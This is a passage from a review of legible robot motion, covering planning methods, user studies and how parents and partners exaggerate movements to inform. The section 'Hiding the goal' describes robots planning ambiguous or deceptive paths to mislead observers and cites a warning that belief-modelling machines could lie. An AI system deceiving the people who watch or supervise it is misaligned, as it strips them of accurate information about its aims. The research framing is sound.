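A robot can also reveal its goal by what it does first. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, imagine a robot that can build either chairs or tables. Both need legs, but only a chair needs a seat and a back. A watcher can tell straight away that the robot is building a chair if it starts with the seat rather than the legs.

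*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes two of the ways researchers have adapted legibility to such choices. In 2018, MacNally and colleagues introduced transparent planning, in which an agent models how each way of choosing actions would change an observer's beliefs about its goal, and uses its actions to communicate that goal when it has no other channel. In 2020, Miura and Zilberstein proposed legible Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a standard model for choosing actions whose results are uncertain, and in their version the agent also tracks the observer's beliefs. They too ran into the problem of the absurd path, since an agent can keep making its goal clearer by taking less efficient actions, and someone has to decide how much inefficiency to accept.

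*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a related method that rewards legibility. The agent receives more reward for actions that make an observer likelier to identify its true objective, and then learns or computes the behaviour that earns the most. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) does not need a goal location, because its observer tries to identify the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions. This helps when the agent's objective is spread over a region or has no end point. The resulting paths still curve much as the robot arm's did.

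Kulkarni and colleagues count the goals that remain possible instead of estimating how likely each is. Their observer knows how the agent's actions work but receives only partial reports of them. In one example, sensors show whether a gripper lifted a block from the table or from another block, but not which block. The observer keeps a list of every state consistent with the reports so far. A plan is j-legible if it achieves the true goal and, at the end, the observer's list contains at most j of the candidate goals.

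This observer rules out a goal only when no sequence of actions, however wasteful, could have reached it and produced the same reports, because it doesn't assume that the agent is rational. It would therefore learn nothing about A from a hand heading straight for B until the movement was over. The definition also ignores timing, because the observer receives the reports after the plan has finished. In the furniture example, any completed chair has a seat, so a robot that fitted the seat last would score as well as one that fitted it first, which loses the benefit the example was meant to illustrate. The method does give a guarantee, which a probability can't, but Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

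### Choosing among plans that already exist

Persiani and Hellström avoid building a special planner. They use PDDL, a standard language for describing actions by their preconditions and effects, for which many good planners already exist. Their method has three steps:

1. An ordinary planner generates k different plans that all achieve the true goal, by repeatedly forbidding the plans it has already found.
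2. The program translates each plan into the observer's picture of the situation, which may lack things that the robot knows.
3. It scores how clearly each plan reveals the goal, averaged over its steps, subtracts γ times the plan's length, and picks the best.

The translation matters when the robot and the observer know different things. In the paper's example, a robot searches a contaminated building while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot has found obstacles that the map doesn't show. Its most legible route to a room crosses some of them, because the easier way around would look to the commander like a trip to a different room.

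To score a plan, the program needs an estimate of how probable the observer thinks each goal is. For each goal, it divides the cost of the best possible plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. This ratio, R, is 1 if the actions fit an efficient plan and lower if they involve a detour. The observer's belief in a goal is proportional to exp(R / τ) times the goal's prior, where τ is a temperature. Unlike Ramírez and Geffner's method, which subtracts the two costs, the ratio does not cancel out wasted effort. In the two-goal example with τ at 0.1, this observer would be 83% sure of B at (1, 2) but only 55% sure at (10, 2), because after such a long detour the actions look almost equally inefficient for both goals.

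Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems per domain and four candidate goals per problem. The table gives average results relative to the most efficient plan. A legibility of 1.54 means the chosen plan scored 54% higher, but the score is based on cross-entropy, a measure of how far the observer's beliefs are from the truth, and not directly on probability.

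| Penalty on length (γ) | Plans compared (k) | Legibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 200 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, going from 100 plans to 200 raised average legibility by about 8% and average cost by about 42%. Results varied widely between domains. When the observer saw every action and the program compared 200 plans without a penalty, legible plans for moving around a campus scored 1.32 with only 10% more cost. Plans for a block-stacking puzzle scored 2.44 but had more than six times the cost of the lowest-cost plans, and the program found no improvement in an intrusion-detection domain.

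Persiani and Hellström trace the longest plans to loops of actions that keep raising the score, even though their formula penalizes waste. The averaging may be part of the cause, since a robot that has already made its goal clear can raise its average by prolonging its plan. Setting γ to 0.1 eliminated the extra plan cost but also nearly all of the extra legibility, so a designer has to find a value that balances the two, which will differ by domain.

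Hiding some of the actions from the observer had no consistent effect either. As the share of hidden information rose from 0 to 80%, the legibility gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in the logistics domain but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. All of these figures come from a simulated observer, and the program used the same model to choose its plans and to score them, so the results show that the search works but not that a person would find the plans clearer.

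### Hiding the goal

A robot that can predict what an observer will conclude can also hide its goal. In the two-goal example, a hand that goes straight up the middle to (0, 2) before turning to B leaves the observer 50% sure of each goal, and a hand that goes to (−1, 2) first leaves the observer 70% sure of A. The ambiguous path is exactly as long as the one through (1, 2), which gives a small hint, and the deceptive path is exactly as long as the one through (2, 2), which gives a large hint. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extends the legibility formulas to deception, and Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) describe a method that can produce anything from highly legible to highly ambiguous motion. Kulkarni and colleagues define a k-ambiguous plan as one that leaves at least k goals possible. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), the same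 three researchers look for a single plan that is clear to friendly observers and obscure to hostile ones. This requires the two groups to see or know different things. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, warn that machines able to model people's beliefs could use this ability to lie to them. However, the path through (−1, 2) deceives only an observer who takes it for an ordinary reach. An observer who suspects a trick may see the hand move towards A and guess B.

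## What legible motion does for the people who watch it

A robot can compute a legibility score without observers, but the score only predicts what people will conclude. In the first tests of that prediction, Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of the beginning of a reaching movement and asked them to guess its target and rate their confidence. A movement counted as more legible if people guessed correctly earlier and with more confidence. The results supported the claim that the movement people expect is sometimes different from the legible one.

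Dragan and Srinivasa then tested how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. Legibility rose significantly up to the limit they set on inefficiency. When the robot exceeded that limit, viewers found the movement confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew its goal. They had probably begun to consider explanations that weren't on the robot's list of goals.

### Working beside the robot

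In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a real robot, so they could act on their guesses about its goal instead of only watching a video. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour, so anyone who recognised the target early could start early. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional motion avoids collisions and gets to the cup but may wander on the way. The researchers made every reach last the same time and measured the third of four orders, when the possible cups stood close together and far from the robot.

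Participants found predictable motion significantly easier to work with than functional motion, and legible motion was easier still. The comparison put functional motion at a disadvantage, because its planner produces a different path each time and the researchers deliberately used the least legible of a small set. Some participants thought the robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them, although the robot's observer model did not include either possibility.

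The researchers had predicted that people would rate the legible reach as clearer but less expected. Instead, participants tended to feel that they would have expected whichever motion was easier to coordinate with. In a follow-up where people didn't need to work out the robot's goal, this effect disappeared, and they rated the direct reach as more expected. An exaggerated movement therefore seems odd mainly to people who don't need the information in it, such as someone who already knows which cup the robot is fetching.

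### Which way will it pass?

The tea robot never had to react to its partner, but pedestrians and robots have to react to each other, and a pedestrian may not care where the robot is ultimately going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a board at each end. A robot always travelled the other way, so each person kept meeting it head-on.

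Each participant met five versions of the robot. One made its destination legible. Another chose at random which side to pass on and made that choice clear. Two versions adapted to the person. The first predicted which side the person would take and signalled the opposite side, while the second, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever way the robot and the person were already starting to pass. The last version had no legibility term.

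| What the robot made legible | Competence rating (1–9) | Seconds before closest approach when a safe gap was settled | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Passing side, predicted from the person | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Passing side, random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

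The third column gives the moment from which the person and the robot would have passed at least 0.8 metres apart if both had kept their current speed and direction. People also changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side robots than with the other two.

Making the robot's destination legible didn't help because participants already knew it. The hallway had two ends, and the robot always went from one to the other. The efficient path was also the most legible one, so the robot didn't need to swerve to show where it was going. Participants complained that it ignored where they were and took the path they were already on.

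The random-side robot shows that a signal can help even when the robot ignores local custom. Across the experiment, 69% of encounters used the same passing side, which suggests that people preferred that side. The random-side robot used it only 51% of the time, compared with 76% for the robot with no legibility term, yet it established a safe gap almost a second earlier. Its competence rating was no higher, and some participants felt that it didn't adapt to them.

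Goyal and colleagues take an early safe gap as a sign that the pedestrian has understood the robot's intention. But a robot that moves aside early opens the gap even if the pedestrian understands nothing and walks straight on, and the robots that settled the gap early also did more of the avoiding. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going didn't differ significantly between versions, though they may have taken the question to be about the destination. The experiment is good evidence for committing to a side early, but it doesn't separate the benefit of being understood from the benefit of getting out of the way.

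### People who are busy or looking elsewhere

A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the two adaptive robots and the one without a legibility term. Goyal and colleagues model distraction as a higher temperature in the observer's inference, so a completely distracted pedestrian would find every intention equally likely. They expected clear signals to matter more to distracted people.

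The results didn't support this. Distracted participants reported about twice the mental demand of the first group and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11, but Goyal and colleagues found no evidence that the distraction changed any robot's advantage. Social Momentum still settled a safe gap 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot with no legibility term, and people still walked more smoothly beside it. However, participants' ratings of the three robots no longer differed significantly.

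Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people rely on simple motion cues at the edge of their attention. The robot's own avoidance could also explain the result. The distraction may have been fairly mild, since 91% of participants got a perfect score on the questions. The robot also moved at only a third of a metre per second. Someone who steps in front of a faster robot while reading a message may not get the same benefit.

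Even attentive observers can't use a signal they can't see. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed robot waiters that, like Legibot, make their revealing movements where a particular diner can see them, and tested the paths on 300 people using first-person videos of a restaurant. A path tailored to one diner may be less useful to another. A sideways bend is easy to see from directly ahead of the robot, but from the side it looks like a small change in distance, which is much harder to judge. Computing legibility on a floor plan, as if everyone were looking down from the ceiling, doesn't account for this difference.

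### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

In the studies so far, the robot revealed its own goal, but *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses legible motion to reveal the robot's belief about the user's goal. The system is for people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot infers which object the user wants from how they push the stick, then helps move the arm there. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help towards the tissue looks just like help towards the cup, so the user can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick.

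At each moment, the legible version considers several movements towards the object it predicts the user wants. It estimates how likely each movement would be if the user wanted that object, and how likely it would be if the user wanted the object most easily confused with it. The robot favours movements that are much more likely in the first case and still make progress. It also takes more control when its confidence is high and it is close to the object, and takes full control if the user releases the stick.

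Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked them which target the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, 96% with a moderate weight on legibility, and 99% with a high weight. When asked whether the robot had understood them, they said yes in 38% of ordinary trials, against 96% and 99% of the legible ones. These last figures are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot's guess was right. The targets were only about two degrees apart as seen from the start, so the robot also had little evidence of which one the user wanted, and users who said no may have been correct.

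They then tested 15 people with a real robot arm and two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced the effort people put into the joystick by 27% and raised their average rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Each reach also took longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra time could be worthwhile for someone who finds the joystick tiring, though Liu and colleagues don't say whether any participants had a motor impairment.

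More legibility wasn't always better. In the simulation, raising the weight on legibility from moderate to high made the robot seem more intuitive, but the average rating for collaboration stayed at about 7 out of 10, and some participants found the robot too assertive. Users already know their own goal, so once they can see that the robot has inferred it, exaggerating the motion further only gets in the way.

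Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, but the robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, and the user's share can fall from 60% to 20%. That would make it harder for the user to steer away from the wrong object.

### When people can correct the robot

If legible motion exposes mistakes sooner, people who supervise a robot should correct it sooner and more accurately. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. The robot was set to succeed on either 75% of attempts (competent) or 25% (incompetent). It moved legibly, predictably or in a deliberately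 misleading way, with ten people in each of the six combinations.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections, and it had no significant effect on how well people judged whether a correction was needed. This may be because legible motion helps mainly early in a movement, and people stepped in late, when a predictable motion had nearly reached its goal too. When they corrected the competent robot, an average of 16% of a legible path remained, or 14% of a predictable one. With the incompetent robot, about 4% or 5% remained in either case.

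The kind of mistake may also have mattered. In half of the planned failures, the robot was going to put the shape down near the correct hole instead of in it. Exaggeration can help someone tell a reach for the red hole from a reach for the blue one, but it isn't much use for spotting a near miss.

The robot's competence had a clearer effect, but it was the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected. People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's planned failures and 3% of the competent robot's. They unnecessarily corrected 2% of the incompetent robot's planned successes and 10% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

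This matters for a robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval. If we combine these rates with the planned success rates, about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected attempts would have been failures, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. (Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7% for this measure, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.) Legible motion may also make corrections harder to interpret. With the incompetent robot, a more forceful correction was a significantly weaker sign of precision when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. This result needs repeating because each group had only ten people and the analysis treated each person's corrections as independent.

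### Learning the observer model from data

The robots in most of these studies used a hand-written formula to predict what people would infer. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, propose learning the prediction instead. Researchers already show people movements and count how often they pick each goal, so a neural network could learn to reproduce those counts. For each candidate goal, SLOT-V scores every point on the path by its position relative to that goal and adds up the scores. It then converts the totals into probabilities. Because it scores one goal at a time, the same network can handle a table with more objects or a different arrangement. Earlier systems that learned movements directly from people's guesses generally needed retraining for a new scene.

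However, Wallkötter and colleagues haven't yet trained SLOT-V on people's guesses. To check that the network could learn existing hand-written formulas, they used them to label 100,000 simulated movements. It matched Dragan and Srinivasa's formula with 94% accuracy on new movements in familiar scenes and about 90% when the objects were in new positions. This is evidence that the network is flexible enough, but a network trained this way also reproduces the formula's errors about people. It also needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label by hand.

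Labels from people would correct some of SLOT-V's mistakes, such as a wrong assumption about what looks efficient, but others come from its design. It divides all the probability among the goals on its list, so it can't predict that a viewer will decide the robot is broken. Its network learned to imitate a formula that scores movements as they look from the observer's position, but that position isn't an input, so a robot would need another network for someone sitting across the table. The network also has no input for whether the observer is paying attention or already knows the goal. Given the same reach, it would make the same prediction for a tea-maker waiting to learn the colour of the cup and for one who had chosen it.

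## How people change their movements for infants and partners

People adjust their movements to whoever is watching. A father moves differently when he shows his baby how to stack cups than when he shows the baby's mother. Someone who has to grasp an object at the same moment as a partner reaches higher or lower than usual if the partner doesn't know where to grasp it. In both cases, the person still completes the task but changes the movement so that it also informs someone else.

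Psychologists have mostly studied these two cases separately. They call the changes for infants motionese, after "motherese", the speech adults use with babies. They call the changes for a partner sensorimotor communication, or signalling. A review by Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues (2026), *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, compares the two.

### How parents move when they teach

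The word "motionese" comes from Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes their 2002 experiment, in which mothers demonstrated five new objects either to their own infant or to another adult. *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning* (Nagai and Rohlfing, 2009) lists the six ways the demonstrations for infants differed. Mothers came closer to the infant, interacted more, showed more enthusiasm, used a wider range of motion, repeated more and kept their actions simpler. Deaf mothers make similar changes in sign language, signing more slowly and with more exaggeration and repetition to a deaf infant than to a deaf friend.

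Brand and colleagues relied on viewers' ratings of the videos. Rohlfing (2022) remarks that researchers have described the changes in action less exactly than the changes in speech. Motion tracking gives more detail. Rohlfing and colleagues (2006) tracked parents stacking cups and found that they paused more often and for longer in front of infants. The parents also broke a rounded movement into several straight ones, which gives "simpler" a more definite meaning.

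Pace doesn't always change in the same direction. In *Motion tracking of parents’ infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions*, van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that parents moved faster for infants than for adults when they showed how to shake a rattle, but slower when they showed how to turn on a light switch. With infants, they repeated each action more, performed it closer to the infant and showed its effect for longer.

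How mothers repeat actions for their infants also depends on the object. In *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object* (2009), 39 mothers demonstrated six objects to their infants. They were more likely to repeat a whole series of steps with the three objects that produced an obvious result only after several steps in the right order.

### What infants get from it

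Brand and Shallcross found that infants of 6 to 8 months and of 11 to 13 months preferred watching demonstrations made for infants to ones made for adults. Williamson and Brand found that two-year-olds were more likely to copy an action after an infant-directed demonstration. But the adults in that experiment changed several things together, including the size of their movements, their enthusiasm and their distance from the child, so it's hard to say which mattered. Koterba and Iverson asked caregivers to vary only size and repetition. Infants of 8 to 10 months looked longer at demonstrations with large or repeated movements than at demonstrations with neither.

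Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration*, tested whether the size of a movement by itself attracts attention. They made videos of an avatar putting rings on a peg, building a tower of cups and dropping balls into a bucket, so that they could vary only how high it lifted each object. Each 15-month-old saw one task with normal lifts, another with high lifts and a third with an irregular mixture. The researchers recorded theta power, the strength of a brain rhythm that rises with attention, and then gave the infants the toys.

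| Lifts in the video | Theta power at the front of the head | Infants who did the task with all the toys in reach (of 23) | Infants who did it with only the right toys in reach (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.53 | 2 | 9 |
| High | 7.84 | 7 | 12 |
| Mixed | 10.35 | 6 | 12 |

The mixture produced the strongest response, and there was no evidence that high lifts alone produced a stronger response than normal ones. The result is tentative because the difference was significant at only one of three electrodes and the analysis left out 24 of the 47 infants tested, half of them because of a randomisation error. The infants' behaviour with the toys also did not follow the same pattern, since they did the task about as often after high lifts as after mixed ones. Meyer and colleagues report that infants with higher theta power during the mixed lifts were more likely to succeed later, but they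 print the correlation as −0.50, so their interpretation depends on how they coded success.

They think the mixture worked because it was surprising. In their model, an infant estimates the probability of each kind of lift from the lifts seen so far, and surprise is −log₂ of that probability. After four normal lifts, another normal lift has a probability of 5/6 and a surprise of 0.26 bits, while a high lift has a probability of 1/6 and a surprise of 2.58 bits. Surprise predicted theta power slightly better than a measure of the sequence's complexity did.

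Parents may use variation in this way. Fukuyama and colleagues watched mothers teach infants of 11 to 13 months to nest cups. The mothers varied their movements more after the infant did something irrelevant with the cups, and less after the infant did the task correctly.

However, Schreiner (2020) found that mothers' infant-directed speech predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for the mothers' movements. Movement may therefore not be the main way adults help infants learn.

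### How a pause tells a robot where to look

A robot that learns by watching, like an infant, has to work out what to attend to in a scene with a person, a table and some cups. Nagai and Rohlfing tested whether motionese could solve this problem for a robot with no prior knowledge of people or tasks.

They used a saliency model, a program that finds the parts of an image that stand out from their surroundings. It makes separate maps of colour, brightness, edges, flicker and motion, and compares each spot in a map with the area around it. It then strengthens maps that have only a few outstanding spots and weakens maps that have many. It adds the maps together with equal weight and selects every spot that scores at least 90% of the highest value in that frame. If one thing is moving in a still scene, the motion map has a single peak, so the model usually selects the moving thing.

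Fifteen parents of infants aged 8 to 11 months put three coloured cups into a fourth, first for their infant and then for their spouse. The program analysed videos of these demonstrations. In the two seconds before the task and the two seconds after it, the cups tended to attract more of the program's attention when the parent was teaching the infant, though these differences were only statistical trends. During the task, the parent's face attracted significantly more attention in the demonstrations for infants, while the hands tended to attract more in those for spouses.

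Pauses explain much of this. Many parents kept completely still before they began and after they finished, to check whether the infant was engaged. During these pauses the motion map registered no motion, so the bright cups stood out. The program therefore focused on the cups before they had been moved and again when they were all in one place. A learner has to compare these two states to work out the goal. Other parents tapped the first cup on the tray before starting, which added motion but left the cup in its starting position. During the task, parents often stopped their hands and spoke or smiled to the infant just before or just after putting one cup into another. The program then focused on the parent's face, and these shifts in focus marked the boundaries between steps.

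With the spouse, parents kept their hands moving. The cups attracted as much attention during the task as they did with the infant, but mainly because they moved. Their colours and shapes contributed significantly less to that attention than with the infant.

Part of the difference may come from practice, since every parent taught the infant first. Stacking cups also suits the method because it has a visible end state. When a demonstration teaches how to shake salt out of a dispenser, the movement matters more than where things end up, so a robot needs some way to tell which kind of task it is watching. It also has to learn that the smile marks a step and isn't something to copy.

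This observer has no model of the parent, so it doesn't need to detect that anyone is teaching. A keyhole observer that used inverse planning would have more trouble explaining the same demonstration, because the pauses and taps don't help stack the cups. It would have to treat them as noise or as part of the goal.

Nagai and Rohlfing report that people teaching a simulated robot that looked wherever the saliency model directed it began to move as parents do with infants. *Use of speech and motion cues for bootstrapping complex action learning* (Ugur, Baraglia and colleagues, 2015) took motionese as a starting point for teaching iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot.

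### Grasping a bottle together

When two adults act together, one may know something the other doesn't. *Social cues to joint actions* describes a task in which two people sit facing each other, each with an identical bottle-shaped object. They have to grasp their objects at the same moment, either by the narrow top, with thumb and finger, or by the wide bottom, with the whole hand. In the asymmetric version, only the leader knows which part to grasp. The follower has to grasp either the same part as the leader or the other one, and can find out which part to grasp only by watching the leader.

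Leaders in this task exaggerate the height of the wrist and the opening of the hand. They reach higher for the top and lower for the bottom than they do when they don't need to signal. *Joint Action* summarises a related reaching task in which leaders exaggerated the height of their movements so that followers could recognise the target.

Followers also change their movements, but not always usefully. In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) found that followers tended to imitate the leader even when they were supposed to grasp the other part of the object, which made the pair perform worse. Leaders didn't show this tendency. A change in someone's movement during a joint task can therefore be mimicry instead of a signal.

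### The cost of being clear

Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, explain the leader's movements as a trade between effort and the follower's certainty. They start from the range of movements a person would normally make for each action. To signal, the leader avoids the movements that could be mistaken for the alternative. With one alternative, the rule works out roughly as follows, where h is the height of the wrist halfway through the reach:

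P(h when signalling) ∝ P(h | top) × [1 − w × P(h | bottom) / highest value of P(h | bottom)]

The weight w is the amount of signalling, from 0 for none to 1 for the most. We can think of the leader as considering an ordinary reach for the top and rejecting it with a probability that depends on how much it looks like a reach for the bottom.

Suppose the wrist averages 22 cm high on the way to the top and 18 cm on the way to the bottom, with a standard deviation of 2 cm either way. A follower who thought top and bottom equally likely will be 88% sure of the top after seeing the wrist at 22 cm. With w at 0.5, the leader's average height rises to 22.3 cm, where the follower would be 91% sure, and with w at 1 it rises to 22.7 cm, where the follower would be 94% sure. If the usual heights were 24 and 16 cm, full signalling would raise the average by only half a millimetre, because ordinary reaches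 would already be easy to tell apart.

To decide how much to signal, the leader weighs the two sides. In outline, the leader picks the w that minimises:

D(signalling movements, usual movements) + L(threshold − P(action | movement))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it represents the extra muscular or planning effort of moving unusually. P(action | movement) is the leader's estimate of how sure the follower will be of the action, and the threshold is how sure the follower needs to be to recognise it. L is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, so more exaggeration gains little once the follower is well past the threshold. A robot that maximises Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score has no such point at which to stop exaggerating.

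When there are more than two possible movements, the signal a leader needs to give depends on which alternative the follower has in mind. In a simulation with movements to the left, centre and right, the leftward movement had to deviate further and for longer to stand out from one alternative than from the other. A leader who guesses the follower's alternative wrongly may stop signalling too soon.

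Pezzulo and colleagues compared their model with recordings of leaders in a joint-grasping task. The model reproduced the leaders' movements much better with signalling than without. But they chose the amount of signalling that best fitted the recordings rather than predicting it from the costs and benefits, so the comparison supports their account of what a signal looks like more than their account of why people send it. They also admit that their cost term ignores muscles and joints, and that a brain may not be able to work out the follower's benefit for every value of w during a reach.

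### When the signal fades

If signalling takes effort, people should stop when their partner no longer needs it. The best-fitting amount of signalling did change during a single reach. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that leaders may ease off once they see the follower heading confidently for the right place. They also point out that deviating near the end of the reach could make the leader miss the bottle, and the recordings don't show which reason applied.

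Changes between trials are easier to interpret. In *Interactional leader–follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* (2015), Candidi, Curioni and colleagues had pairs repeat a task with regularities they could learn. Leaders adjusted their signalling to the pair's earlier performance, and this signalling improved the pair's later performance. In their 2026 review, Sacheli and colleagues take this as evidence that people signal when they have to and cut back afterwards. They also cite work by Schmitz and colleagues in which people sometimes kept signalling when they no longer had to, apparently to keep the system of signals working. A partner who sees a familiar exaggerated movement therefore can't be sure that the actor still thinks it necessary.

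### Teaching a sequence and keeping time with it

Motionese and signalling both make movements larger, but they differ in speed. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz asked adults either to teach a sequence of movements to a beginner or to perform the same sequence in time with a partner. People enlarged their movements in both cases but slowed down only when trying to keep time. In a second experiment, observers saw the movements only as moving points of light and could reliably tell from size and speed whether the person had been teaching or synchronising.

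People who need to coordinate also vary their movements less from one trial to the next, which makes them easier to predict, while parents who are teaching may vary theirs more to regain an infant's attention. Sacheli and colleagues try to explain both by proposing that people add surprise to attract attention or make alternatives easier to tell apart, and add predictability to help with timing. An account that allows for either could fit almost any result, so its value depends on the predictions they make in advance. They expect adults who coordinate with infants to move more predictably when timing has to be precise, to exaggerate when the infant might confuse two targets, and to stop exaggerating once the routine is familiar. Nobody has tested this yet, because studies of adults moving for infants have been about teaching.

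### Affection, coordination and the intention to inform

Some of these changes might have nothing to do with informing anyone. *Motherese in Interaction*, a review, treats sharing emotion as part of infant-directed speech. Movements can also express emotion, and *Infants' sensitivity to emotional expressions in actions*, by Schröer, Çetin and colleagues, notes that infants are sensitive to this by the end of their first year. Parents might make big, lively movements out of affection, and infants might learn more simply because they are happier.

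Parents speed up for a rattle and slow down for a light switch, and they repeat whole series of steps mainly when the order matters. These choices follow what the infant has to learn about the object, so affection alone doesn't explain them. In the avatar experiment, the avatar wore a cap over the upper half of its face and lifted the toys in silence, so the infants' extra attention to mixed lifts can't have come from a warmer face or voice. The experiment shows how a movement can affect an infant, but not why parents make it.

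Newman-Norlund and colleagues separated the effect of what people believe about a partner from the effect of how the partner behaves. Adults moved a token on a virtual game board to show a partner where to go. They changed the timing of their movements more when they thought the partner was a child, although the partner was always another adult. Childish behaviour therefore can't explain the difference, but the adults may have moved differently because they felt warmer towards a child.

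The main rival explanation for how people change their movements with adult partners is that they are only making the timing easier, and this accounts for some of the evidence. In an experiment by Vesper and colleagues, pairs tried to touch their targets at the same moment. When they could hear each other arrive but could see little of each other's movements, they made their timing more regular, which helps a partner keep time without revealing a goal. Good coordination doesn't require the leader to help. In *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*, followers sped up at corners and cut them to keep time with leaders who never adapted to them. The researchers found no difference between these pairs and pairs who could adapt to each other, but the statistical evidence that there was no difference was weak.

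In the joint-grasping task, the leader reaches higher than usual for the top and lower than usual for the bottom. This is better evidence of informing because being careful or keeping a steady rhythm would not explain shifts in opposite directions. Both shifts make sense if the leader is making each grasp harder for the follower to mistake for the other.

Macaque mothers also exaggerate their movements in front of infants. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* reports that mothers who floss their teeth with hair pause more and repeat the action more often when their infant is nearby. They might be teaching, or the infant might be interrupting them. To find out which, researchers could check whether a mother still pauses and repeats more when her infant can't see her hands or already knows how to floss.

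Pezzulo and colleagues call human signalling intentional because it requires weighing drawbacks against benefits, though they allow that it need not be conscious. This is a weak test, since people also balance effort against accuracy when they make an ordinary reach. Their theory also doesn't require the partner to notice the signal, so the signalling it describes belongs to the middle grade of action, as does legible robot motion.

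They do suggest that a partner could detect signalling by checking whether a movement fits the signalling pattern better than the usual one. In the bottle example, once the follower knows that the leader grasped the top, even a very high wrist is at most 1.35 times as likely if the leader was signalling fully as if the leader wasn't, because ordinary reaches are sometimes high too. Starting from even odds, the follower would need at least eight such reaches to reach ten-to-one odds that the leader was signalling. A wrist at 20 cm, which fits both grasps equally well, is stronger evidence against signalling, because it is only about half as likely if the leader was signalling.

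## How showing a task differs from doing it

The leader in the bottle task only has to convey where to grasp, but teaching a task usually involves more. Someone cooking chicken washes their hands after touching the raw meat and carries on. If a beginner is watching, the same cook might make sure the beginner sees the washing, because the beginner has to learn what to avoid while cooking as well as what the finished meal looks like.

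In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) modelled this difference and tested it on people. Their demonstrator knows a reward function, a rule that assigns points to each situation, and the observer has to infer it. A reward function can describe both a goal and what makes one route to it better than another. Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning, and their algorithms typically assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task.

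### From doing to showing in three steps

The model starts with a demonstrator who ignores the observer and chooses each action with noisy rationality, as in inverse planning. P_doing(path | reward) is the probability that this demonstrator would take the whole path, given the reward function.

A literal observer, who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, then applies Bayes' rule. The model treats all the candidate reward functions as equally likely beforehand, so the prior drops out:

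P_observing(reward | path) ∝ P_doing(path | reward)

A demonstrator who wants to teach works out what this observer would conclude from each path, and favours paths that lead to the right conclusion:

P_showing(path | reward) ∝ P_observing(reward | path)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours convincing paths. At zero, the demonstrator picks paths at random. At one, the chance of picking a path is proportional to how much it would convince the observer, and at very high values the demonstrator always picks the most convincing path.

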